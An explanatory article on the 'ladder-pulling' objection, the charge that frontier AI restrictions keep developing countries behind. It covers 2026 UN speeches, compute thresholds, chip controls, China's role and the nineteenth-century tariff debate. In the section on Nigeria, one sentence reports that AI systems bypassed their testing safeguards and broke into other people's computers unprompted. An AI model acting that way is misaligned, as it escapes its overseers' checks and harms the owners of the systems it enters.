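# The ladder-pulling objection: frontier AI restrictions and late-developing countries

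## What is the ladder-pulling objection to frontier AI rules?

The ladder-pulling objection is that some rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would keep today's leaders ahead. In recent years governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed that developers of such systems pass safety tests, hold licences or stay below a ceiling on computing power, and that some countries be denied the best chips or models. A few American and Chinese firms built the leading systems before most of the rules existed. Critics argue that a country starting later would have to develop its own systems under restrictions the leaders never faced. If it could not, they say, it would remain a customer for the leaders' products and have to follow rules it had little part in writing.

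The ladder image comes from older disputes over trade, where the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List and, much later, the economist Ha-Joon Chang used it to criticize rich countries. In the AI debate, the complaint comes mostly from or on behalf of the Global South, the loose grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific (some authors say Global Majority). In September 2026, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries must not become "mere users" of technology from elsewhere, nor mere recipients of norms that others shape, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

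### Basic terms

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds in huge amounts of text and other data, and the program adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve. After training, the model runs each time someone asks it a question.

Compute is the computing power that training and running require, and the chips that supply it. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, for instance a single multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the total is

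training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that one chip performs 10^15 operations a second and spends 40 percent of that capacity on useful work. A developer with ten thousand such chips finishes the run in about five weeks. A developer with a hundred needs more than nine years. This is why so much of the argument concerns chips.

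A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and much-used argument for rules, instead defined frontier models by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Under the first definition, rules would always apply to the leaders, because the threshold moves with them. The second matters more to latecomers, since rules tied to a fixed level of danger apply only to the leaders today but will reach everyone who follows as the technology spreads.

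Lawmakers have two main ways to set when a rule applies. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or ban applies. Regulators can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it measures what goes into the model rather than how dangerous it is. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests. It tracks the danger more closely, but it depends on good tests and people qualified to run them.

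An export control is a government rule that requires a licence before goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or persons. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such a model gives a country without large data centres a shortcut, because the country can adapt a model that someone else paid to train.

### The argument step by step

Few of those who press the objection spell out every step. A complete version needs something like the following.

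1. The firms and countries now at the frontier got there by training ever larger models on as many advanced chips as they could obtain, without the restrictions now in force or under discussion.
2. Frontier rules forbid those means, ration them or raise their price.
3. The leaders keep what they gained earlier: trained models, data centres, revenue and experienced staff.
4. Some latecomers would reach the frontier, or come much closer to it, if the rules did not stand in their way.
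5. A country that stays far behind suffers a serious and lasting loss of income, security or control over its own affairs.
6. It is wrong to impose such a loss on others without their consent, unless the rule averts a grave danger, no more equal rule would avert it, and those who lose receive something in return.
7. Frontier rules do not meet these conditions.
8. Therefore the rules wrong the latecomers, who have good reason to refuse them.

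The objection's opening premise is sound for American firms but needs a qualification for Chinese ones, which have worked under American chip controls since 2022. The objection depends far more on whether latecomers would get near the frontier without the rules, because a rule can take from a country only what that country would otherwise have had. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a projection that the cost of training a prominent model will reach a billion dollars by 2027. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) adds that high public debt leaves many governments little room for costly AI industrial policy. Where lack of money already keeps local firms below a compute threshold, the threshold takes nothing from the country, at least for now.

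Not everyone agrees that staying behind the frontier is a great loss. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*, advises developing countries to adapt existing models to local languages and needs, which costs far less than building their own, and to buy from several suppliers. The World Bank report also concedes that these countries may come to depend on technologies they do not control. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* gives a reason to think that buying and adapting models will not be enough. Many poor countries hope to grow by selling office work and digital services abroad. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, these countries lose the early stages of export-led development, and the income goes to the systems' owners. This argument assumes that AI can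 replace remote workers, but much of the case for strict frontier rules also assumes very powerful systems.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) disagree with the objectors about whether the rules are justified. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, they argue that unsafe AI would most harm states with few resources to absorb the damage, so safety measures are a condition of development rather than an obstacle to it. If they are right, some of the restrictions that appear to set these states back actually protect them.

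### Leaders and latecomers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) refers to only two jurisdictions where developers build frontier models. American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Chinese firms. Here, "incumbent" means a firm or country already at the frontier when a rule takes effect.

The latecomers have much less in common. They range from countries like India, which has its own AI industry and a public translation platform, Bhashini, to states with no AI data centre. Bhashini handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) reports that 32 countries host advanced, specialised data centres, and that Latin America and Africa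 together have under 3 percent of the world's computing capacity. A ban on very large training runs might one day stop an Indian firm, but the more immediate danger for a state with no data centre is losing a foreign supplier.

Wealthy countries without a frontier developer are also latecomers in AI and share some of the grievance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* defines its "middle powers" by their lack of a frontier developer, whatever their level of development. Wealthy latecomers can often use the size of their markets to bargain, but this is seldom possible for late-developing countries, meaning those that industrialise or build an AI industry after others have taken the lead.

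### Intent, effect and procedure

People who speak of ladder-pulling may be making any of three claims, each of which depends on different evidence: that incumbents want the rules in order to stay ahead (intent), that the rules keep others behind whether or not anyone wants that (effect), or that those bound by the rules had no say in them (procedure).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is a current target of the charge of intent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on risk could keep up. He gave safety as his reason and acknowledged that such advocacy had already brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve those it regulates. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes that accusation at length, arguing that heavy compliance costs would stifle new companies while established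 ones could pay, and that some of the outside evaluators he favours have ties to Anthropic. The article accepts that he may have some benevolent intentions. Its main evidence is that Anthropic would gain, but this is weak evidence of motive because a sincere advocate in his position would gain as well.

Internal documents and lobbying records would reveal more about a firm's motives, as would its conduct when a rule hurts it more than it hurts its challengers. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay is a real sacrifice, though a small one compared with the value of a lasting lead. Incumbents also disagree. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes an industry-wide slowdown, which weakens any theory that incumbents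 are plotting together.

States are open about wanting to stay ahead in AI. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States was leading China "and everyone else" and would keep it that way. But in the same speech he rejected any global scheme to control AI. His words support the charge that American export controls are intended to keep other countries behind much better than they support the same charge against international safety rules, which his government opposes.

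Gordon LaForge of New America, a Washington think tank, states the claim about effect perhaps most clearly. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) argues that efforts to contain AI would "cement the power of large rich-world incumbents" and hamper newcomers in the developing world. These efforts range from the British safety summit of 2023 to calls for a pause or an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He does not accuse anyone of planning this effect or think the world should ignore misuse. He thinks licensing and heavy reporting might suit Brussels or Beijing and still stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília.

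Testing this prediction requires comparing what happens under the rules with what would have happened without them. The useful evidence would be projects that a firm gave up because of a rule, chips that a government refused to license, compliance costs relative to the cost of the training run, and the gap between leaders and followers before and after a rule took effect. Some advocates of restriction already concede part of the objection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies that would receive most advanced chips first, and says this would concentrate frontier training further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

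The evidence on the claim about procedure is clearer. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites a UN review of prominent international initiatives on AI governance, which found that every member of the G7 group of rich democracies was party to all of them and more than a hundred states were party to none. LaForge reports that of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China and 7 percent from Latin America and Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) finds that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and warns of "governance dependency" on top of dependence on foreign technology.

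These figures show unequal participation in AI governance overall. Most of the documents in LaForge's count are not frontier restrictions, and a seat in a forum does not guarantee influence over its text. Showing that a particular rule lacks consent would require checking who drafted it, who could vote on it and whether outsiders' amendments survived. Even so, the leaders themselves concede much of this complaint. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI cannot rest with laboratories in San Francisco alone.

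One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Every state might vote for a ban that keeps most of them behind, and a small club might write a rule that leaves outsiders no worse off. None of the eight steps above is about motive. Proof that incumbents had a selfish motive would be a reason to distrust what they say about the danger, but the rule could still be necessary.

### Four kinds of restriction

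"Frontier rules" can refer to measures that work in different ways. Some impose duties above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The example model described earlier would just cross that line. Such duties fall first on the incumbents, and a latecomer faces them only when it trains a model above the threshold. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, warns that triggers based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date and suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, which would exempt a small challenger for longer.

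Bans above a threshold go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, one of them would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This ban is conditional, since developers who meet the standard may continue. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wants an indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. A moratorium would stop the leaders too, but it would leave them ahead.

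Chip controls act earlier, on the hardware used for training. The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and the effects reach countries that are not the target. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* cites the American controls as a sign of a rivalry that presses governments in the Global South to align with one bloc or another. Choosing China's bloc may not end their dependence. Dawn's *China’s AI wave*, a Pakistani commentary on the new World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, expects Beijing to build reliance on Chinese infrastructure too.

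Limits on who may use a model include the June 2026 cut-off of access to Anthropic's models and proposals to restrict the release of open weights. These limits can hurt even a country that never meant to train a frontier model, because they affect it as a customer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may even undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

Later sections examine these restrictions one by one, because the objection may hold for one kind and fail for another. For example, a refusal to sell chips can stop a training run that would still be possible under a requirement to test the finished model.

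## Which developing countries raise the objection, and what do they ask for?

Of the governments that spoke about AI at the United Nations in late 2026, Pakistan's came closest to making the full ladder-pulling objection, though it accepted that frontier AI may have to slow down. Most other developing countries made the related complaint that others write the rules without them or that they cannot get the technology, but few opposed rules altogether.

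The main occasion was the General Assembly's annual debate, which opened on 22 September. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who presided over it, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times. On 23 September the Security Council held a session on AI and international security, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. We cannot judge how common each view is from eleven speeches out of 128, but the speeches differ enough to show that "the Global South" has no single position.

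### Limits on conditions

Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Jahangir and Hendrix report that he worried a slowdown might let a small number of countries or companies control access to the technology. Dar objected to one way of slowing down, but did not dispute the danger or the possible need for a slowdown. A slowdown that held back the leaders and left existing models on sale to everyone would probably meet his condition, while one that relied on refusing chips or models to particular countries would not.

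Pakistan had taken a similar line a year earlier. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. He also asked in that speech for a ban on military applications without meaningful human control. On 24 November 2026 another Pakistani envoy, Syed Haider Shah, again made both kinds of demand. News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) reports that he wanted developing countries to take part in developing the technology, and a rule that AI systems never target nuclear command and control.

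Pakistan has its own reasons to want limits. Asif pointed to the four-day conflict with India in May 2025, in which, he said, one nuclear-armed state used autonomous munitions against another. Pakistan's support for restraint therefore seems sincere, since a country can fear both what a stronger neighbour will do with AI and being shut out of the technology.

South Africa also accepts limits. In September, President Cyril Ramaphosa backed Amodei's call for external checks and government oversight of AI companies. He was speaking in New Delhi at the summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. According to The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all*, he said governments should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly. Later that month, his foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake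 in shaping the rules.

### Refusing to put risk first

Nigeria was much less willing to start with the dangers of AI. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the Assembly, reading President Bola Tinubu's address. In the text, published in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), Tinubu compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people.

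Tinubu disputes the size of the danger, which is not quite the ladder-pulling objection. Nigeria's two short paragraphs on AI mention no threshold, treaty or chip control, and contain no accusation that anyone is trying to stay ahead. The full ladder-pulling objection allows an unequal rule if the rule averts a grave danger on fair terms, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated has no need to discuss the terms.

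However, the knife comparison applies only to misuse, where the harm depends on the person using the tool. Much of the alarm in September was instead about AI systems that had bypassed their testing safeguards and broken into other people's computers without anyone telling them to.

Tinubu took a different approach to climate change in the same address. He accepted the danger and, in return for cooperation, asked for technology transfer, help with building capacity, and finance that reflects the historical responsibility of the countries that polluted most. If Nigeria came to see frontier AI as a comparable threat, it could ask for similar things in return.

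A milder version of the same resistance concerns timing. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports his view that countries first have to seize technological opportunities and join the global AI economy. His remark is weak evidence of Mongolian policy because he is no longer president. His argument is strongest against a poor country copying a long rulebook from abroad before it has an industry to regulate. It is weaker against rules for frontier models, because a country at the very beginning has no firms that those rules would cover.

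Argentina's President Javier Milei objected to government control over AI innovation in general, not specifically to its effect on developing countries. He told the Assembly that such control meant giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He was referring to regulators, and "everyone else" includes OpenAI as much as a start-up in Córdoba. He said Argentina's own approach would include a commitment not to regulate pre-emptively, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives.

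Milei's objection differs from Pakistan's because a fairer treaty would not resolve it. If a treaty bound American and Chinese firms as tightly as everyone else, gave both countries a vote and paid for their data centres, Dar would have little left to complain about. Milei would still object, because the treaty would put governments in charge of what people may build. His position is closest to that of President Trump, who also rejects global control of AI and whose country is the furthest ahead in it. Counting Argentina among the ladder-pulling objectors would therefore overstate the group's size.

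### A seat where the rules are written

Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the Assembly that AI will affect every state, so every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules that govern it. John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, backed the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states.

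These speeches are consistent with support for regulation. At an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown in November, someone asked Mottley what should happen if an AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She supported holding the laboratory that built the model accountable and agreed that a government should be able to cut off access to models in an emergency, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. A small state has good reason to want both powers, because it has no frontier developer to protect and an attack on one of its few banks could do great damage.

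Brazil's President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was more critical of the incumbents. He told the UN General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were promoting a race with "no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN, and that failing to regulate big technology firms and AI would be unforgivable. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) takes its report of his speech from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in speeches critical of American companies. Lula thinks the leading companies gain from the lack of rules, which is the reverse of the charge that safety rules protect them.

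A 2024 review by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Chesterman cites, gives some indication of how far developing countries have been absent. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 states were in none of them. The G7 countries were in all seven, but this is weaker evidence of exclusion than it seems, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The absence of 118 states from all seven is harder to dismiss. Several of the other initiatives also began as clubs or invitation-only meetings, but this restricted membership is what the excluded states object to.

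Attendance has improved since. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue together with an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first Dialogue took place in July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in discussions on AI governance. That number can't be subtracted from the 118, which is based on whether countries signed up to particular initiatives, not whether they attended discussions.

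Developing countries' influence has changed much less. The Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, and the next one is in New York in May 2027. The United States decides who may buy American chips, and the European Union decides what developers must do to sell in its market. Countries such as Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo can now discuss these rules at the UN but have no vote on them.

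According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres asked member states in Bridgetown to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within the next year. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) adds that he wanted comparable assessments, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries to test AI systems in local conditions, but not a single model for every country.

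The request for local testing rests on safety as well as fairness. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN scientific panel, said AI models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If so, a developer that tests mainly in English can declare a model safe even though it gives people in Lagos or Port-au-Prince answers that its safeguards would have stopped in English. Regulators who leave those countries out of the testing would miss part of the danger they mean to control.

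### Technology and money

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked the Assembly for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology, so that the digital divide does not become an AI divide. Suminwa used almost the same phrase and backed a proposed UN fund for building AI capacity.

In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) think that such help matters more than representation. They point out that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. Inclusion would mean that these countries could evaluate models themselves, regulate what their ministries buy, build their own datasets and obtain computing power.

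Demands like Rahman's become part of the ladder-pulling objection only once someone asks Bangladesh to accept a restriction. Until then, they concern a lack of affordable access to advanced AI, which Bangladesh would face even if there were no frontier rules. If asked to accept a restriction, Bangladesh could reasonably request technology and money in exchange, and would have a reason to refuse if it didn't get them.

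Some African governments have noticed that they hold minerals the leaders in AI need. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, of which her country mines more than any other. Lamola made the same link for South Africa's minerals and called for more processing and technological development on the continent. It is uncertain how much bargaining power these minerals bring. Most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, and chips use only tiny amounts, so a mining country could raise costs along the supply chain without being able to stop a training run.

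In the passages of their September declaration that The Irish Times quotes, the BRICS leaders call for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible while ensuring that they are safe, secure and reliable. They also mention reducing risks, but they do not complain that frontier rules hold anyone back. The declaration was never likely to be very pointed, because it had to be acceptable to eleven members, including Russia, India, China and Ethiopia, that want different things from AI.

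Cai and Guan roughly sort developing countries by what they can do and what they want. Most African Union members put development first. The Southeast Asian countries in ASEAN try to balance outside rules against one another. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enough resources to seek technological autonomy, and small island states work mainly through regional and international bodies. Barbados fits the last description well, since it has raised its concerns almost entirely through the UN. The African category is less convincing because Nigeria and South Africa disagree about how seriously to take the risk. Cai and Guan expect no united southern bloc in the near term and think loose cooperation is more likely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

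### Who signed the Finland–Norway call

Governments could also sign an appeal for limits on frontier AI, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the list covers twenty states.

Kenya and South Africa signed, through Presidents William Ruto and Cyril Ramaphosa. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which many people would also call developing countries, signed too. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but they are rich, and the UAE is building its own AI industry. No government from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch, and neither did Nigeria or DR Congo.

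The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the appeal. That month, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, emphasized each nation's right to develop its own models. The appeal stayed open for others to join, and a government may be missing only because it had no time to study the text or because nobody asked it to join.

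The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require them to test a frontier model before deploying it and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge it. They asked governments to coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to one another and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

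Under this plan, a model that crosses the threshold triggers a meeting. The plan includes no ban on training, no ceiling on compute and no limit on who may buy chips, so a latecomer gives up little by signing. LaForge feared that heavy licensing would stifle start-ups in Nairobi, yet Kenya's president could support mandatory tests for frontier models because no Kenyan company is close to building one. His signature is good evidence that Kenya accepts safety duties for those at the frontier, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a treaty capping its own future training runs.

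The appeal addresses the objection by saying that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. It does not say who would pay for the expertise it promises to every region, or how states would vote in the new institution. Mottley and Rahman would want answers on both points. Guterres still welcomed the appeal, according to Outlook India.

Two of the eleven BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Finnish and Norwegian text within days of the BRICS declaration. They evidently saw no contradiction in asking for both more access and more control.

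### China's part

China has argued on behalf of late-developing countries, although it is home to some of the leading AI developers. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. Chen writes that at the Shanghai conference a year later, China was courting the Global South with training and infrastructure and seeking more influence over global governance. A body based in Shanghai would give China more control over the agenda and staff than it has in forums founded by G7 countries.

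President Xi Jinping made more specific offers at the BRICS summit in September. He said China would help set up an open-source AI community for the group, support cooperation on large language models, run seminars and training courses, and help members build smart factories. Many Chinese models are open-weight, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on their own servers and control access and price. A ministry in Addis Ababa or Jakarta will keep the advantage of open weights only if Chinese firms continue to release their best models, and reports of new Chinese limits cast some doubt on that.

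China gains from the objection. American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, and its case against them sounds stronger when poorer countries make it too. In his essay on pacing, Amodei called for tighter chip controls on China and a global approach that protected the lead of the United States and its allies, which gave Chinese diplomats an easy example. A country that builds its public services on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and equipment.

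China can use some figures to present itself as still catching up. Cai and Guan cite Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, which puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But these figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

China's interests could therefore diverge from those of the countries it speaks for. Any rule that froze the present ranking would leave China in second place and Bangladesh near the bottom. The Jakarta Post reports that American and Chinese officials were discussing a bilateral channel for AI concerns on the day before the Finnish and Norwegian launch. If the two countries agreed on who may train the largest models, China might have little left to object to, while Dar's complaint about gatekeeping would be stronger.

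Help from China can also create dependence, as the Pakistani commentary on the Shanghai organisation warned. Cai and Guan, writing from a Chinese university, recommend that agreements with outside suppliers contain clauses against lock-in, so that a country can change provider, and they make no exception for Chinese suppliers.

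## When does a restriction keep latecomers behind?

In 1841, Friedrich List accused Britain of building up its factories and shipping behind protective duties until no other country could compete, and then preaching free trade to the rest. Anyone who has reached the summit, he wrote, "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up" so that others cannot follow. Ha-Joon Chang, then at Cambridge, quotes the passage in *Kicking Away the Ladder*, a Foreign Policy In Focus article that draws on his 2002 book of the same name.

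### List's charge against Britain

In *The National System of Political Economy*, List gave the recent example of John Bowring, a British official who had written a report on the German customs union, which taxed imports of ordinary foreign cloth. According to List, Bowring used statistics to show Parliament that German industry was growing so fast that Britain would lose the market unless it lowered its own duties on grain and timber. But he assured the German governments, with hardly any statistics, that their tariffs did them no good. List concluded that Britain wanted to turn Germany into "an English agricultural colony".

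Bowring's own figures contradicted his advice to the Germans, which is better evidence of motive than the fact that Britain would gain. One could check an AI company in a similar way by comparing what it tells foreign governments about the need for limits with what it tells its investors. Chang does not need to prove a motive, since his charge is about effect. He writes in *The real lesson for developing countries* that rich countries are kicking away the ladder "whether intentionally or not".

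His main historical evidence is a set of average tariff rates on manufactured goods, which he takes from the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

| | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 | 1925 | 1931 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 45–55 | 0 | 0 | 5 | no figure | 23 |
| United States | 35–45 | 40–50 | 44 | 37 | 48 | 14 |

British tariffs were still around 50 percent about two generations after the Industrial Revolution began, and Britain abolished most of them only after 1860. The United States kept some of the highest tariffs in the world until the Second World War and championed free trade once its industry had no serious rival. President Ulysses Grant had predicted that America would adopt free trade when it had got all it could out of protection.

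Britain gave up its own tariffs, so the free trade rule it recommended was the same for everyone. List thought the rule was still unequal in effect, because German factories needed protection and British ones no longer did. An AI rule could have the same effect if it banned something only latecomers still need, such as copying stronger models. A cap on the size of training runs is different, because the leaders also want to train larger models.

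According to Chang, leading countries also used cruder methods. They restricted exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, and treaties with Western powers capped Japan's tariffs at 5 percent until 1911. Today's chip controls resemble the machinery bans more than they resemble free-trade advice, because both limit what a latecomer can obtain. Rivals often got around the bans by smuggling machines, hiring away workers and spying. Japan, unable to raise its tariffs, set up state-owned model factories and subsidised its shipbuilders.

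### How protection is supposed to work

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, set out the infant-industry argument in 1791, and List learned it during his years in America in the 1820s. A new factory usually has higher costs than an established foreign rival, but this disadvantage may be temporary. Its workers and managers lack practice and get better as they produce, which economists call learning by doing. It also makes too few units to spread out the cost of its machines. The factory needs sales to gain practice and volume, but it cannot sell while imports are cheaper.

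Suppose imported cloth costs 10 a yard and a new domestic mill needs 12. A 25 percent tariff raises the price of imports to 12.5, so the mill can compete. If experience and higher output cut its costs to 9 within five years, the government can drop the tariff and the mill will survive. Buyers will have overpaid for those five years, so the policy is worthwhile only if the later gains exceed their losses. If the mill's costs never fall below 10, it will need the tariff permanently.

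An article in The Independent compares young industries to children, who need nurturing before they can compete for highly productive jobs. Opponents answer that competition makes firms more productive, so the sooner they face it the better.

List's main argument was that a manufacturer with a secure home market can produce more, and therefore export more cheaply. He pointed out that German exports of cotton cloth had nearly tripled between 1832 and 1837. But the customs union of 1834 also removed trade barriers between the German states, and Chang himself describes German industrial tariffs in this period as mild. Free trade within Germany may have contributed as much to the growth in exports as protection against Britain did.

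List accepted that protection makes a country poorer at first. In a passage reprinted in the Online Library of Liberty's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power*, he says that a nation must give up some of its present wealth to gain skill and productive power. In his example, a fisherman's wealth is his ability to keep catching fish rather than the fish he has. Governments that want to build AI at home when buying it would be cheaper often reason the same way. A ministry that subscribes to a foreign model gets the model's answers but little of the skill that went into building it.

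### Did tariffs make the leaders rich?

Many economists accept that the leaders had high tariffs but doubt that the tariffs made them rich. Douglas Irwin (2004), reviewing Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, complains that Chang treats a correlation as a cause. The United States began with high literacy, widespread land ownership, secure property and a large internal market, and Irwin thinks that even very inefficient trade policies could not have stopped it from growing. He cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that America overtook Britain in income per person largely by raising productivity in services, not in manufacturing.

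This reply is older than List's book. List complains that the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say admitted that nations had grown rich under protective tariffs but claimed without evidence that they had done so despite the tariffs. Irwin does give evidence, but neither he nor Chang measures how America would have fared with low tariffs.

Irwin also objects that Chang studies only countries that became rich. He compares this to a doctor who finds smokers among long-lived people but never checks how many smokers died young. The omission may matter, because Williamson (2003) finds in *Was It Stolper-Samuelson, Infant Industry or Something Else?* that the high-tariff regions between 1789 and 1938 included Latin America and Europe's industrial laggards as well as the United States. Chang's own table lists 1913 tariffs of 84 percent for Russia and 41 percent for Spain, but only 13 percent for Germany.

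In *Did you actually read the book?*, Chang (2007) replies to his critics that protection is usually necessary for development but not sufficient. This answers much of the smoking comparison. Russia and Spain show that high tariffs are not enough, but only a country that succeeded without protection would count against the claim that it is usually necessary. Chang argues that the obvious candidates, the Netherlands and Switzerland, were already close to the technological frontier, and that they also departed from free-market orthodoxy by refusing to grant patents until the early twentieth century. He adds that the critics' rule means little if they have to dismiss nearly every success as an exception.

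However, "some departure from orthodoxy" is so broad that it describes almost every government, including those that failed. Most countries also had no income tax in the nineteenth century, so they had reason to tax imports whether or not they wanted to help industry.

Chang and the economist William Easterly continued the argument in The New York Review of Books in 2009. Chang pointed to Hyundai, which had decades of import bans, tariffs and export subsidies before its cars succeeded abroad. He also claimed that most of today's rich countries had protected industry far more than agriculture. Easterly replied that of the ten countries in Chang's own source, only Australia fitted that description. Hyundai is good evidence that a protected firm can learn to compete, but we can't tell from one success how many protected firms never did.

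There is a logical case for infant-industry protection, although the Cato Institute's *Debunking Protectionist Myths* denies it. A firm that pays to train workers may lose them to rivals, so private investors may spend too little on learning that would benefit the whole industry. But a tariff may not be the best remedy, since a training subsidy might have the same effect at less cost to buyers.

The AI version of the objection can hold even if we don't know whether tariffs helped countries industrialise. Some countries industrialised with low tariffs, but nobody has trained a frontier model without a great deal of compute, so it is much clearer that AI leaders needed compute than that early industrialisers needed tariffs. Irwin's list of American advantages is a harder problem for the objection. If tariffs helped at all, they helped a country that already had literate workers, secure property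 and a large market. Likewise, permission to train a huge model is of little use to a country that lacks the other things needed to train one.

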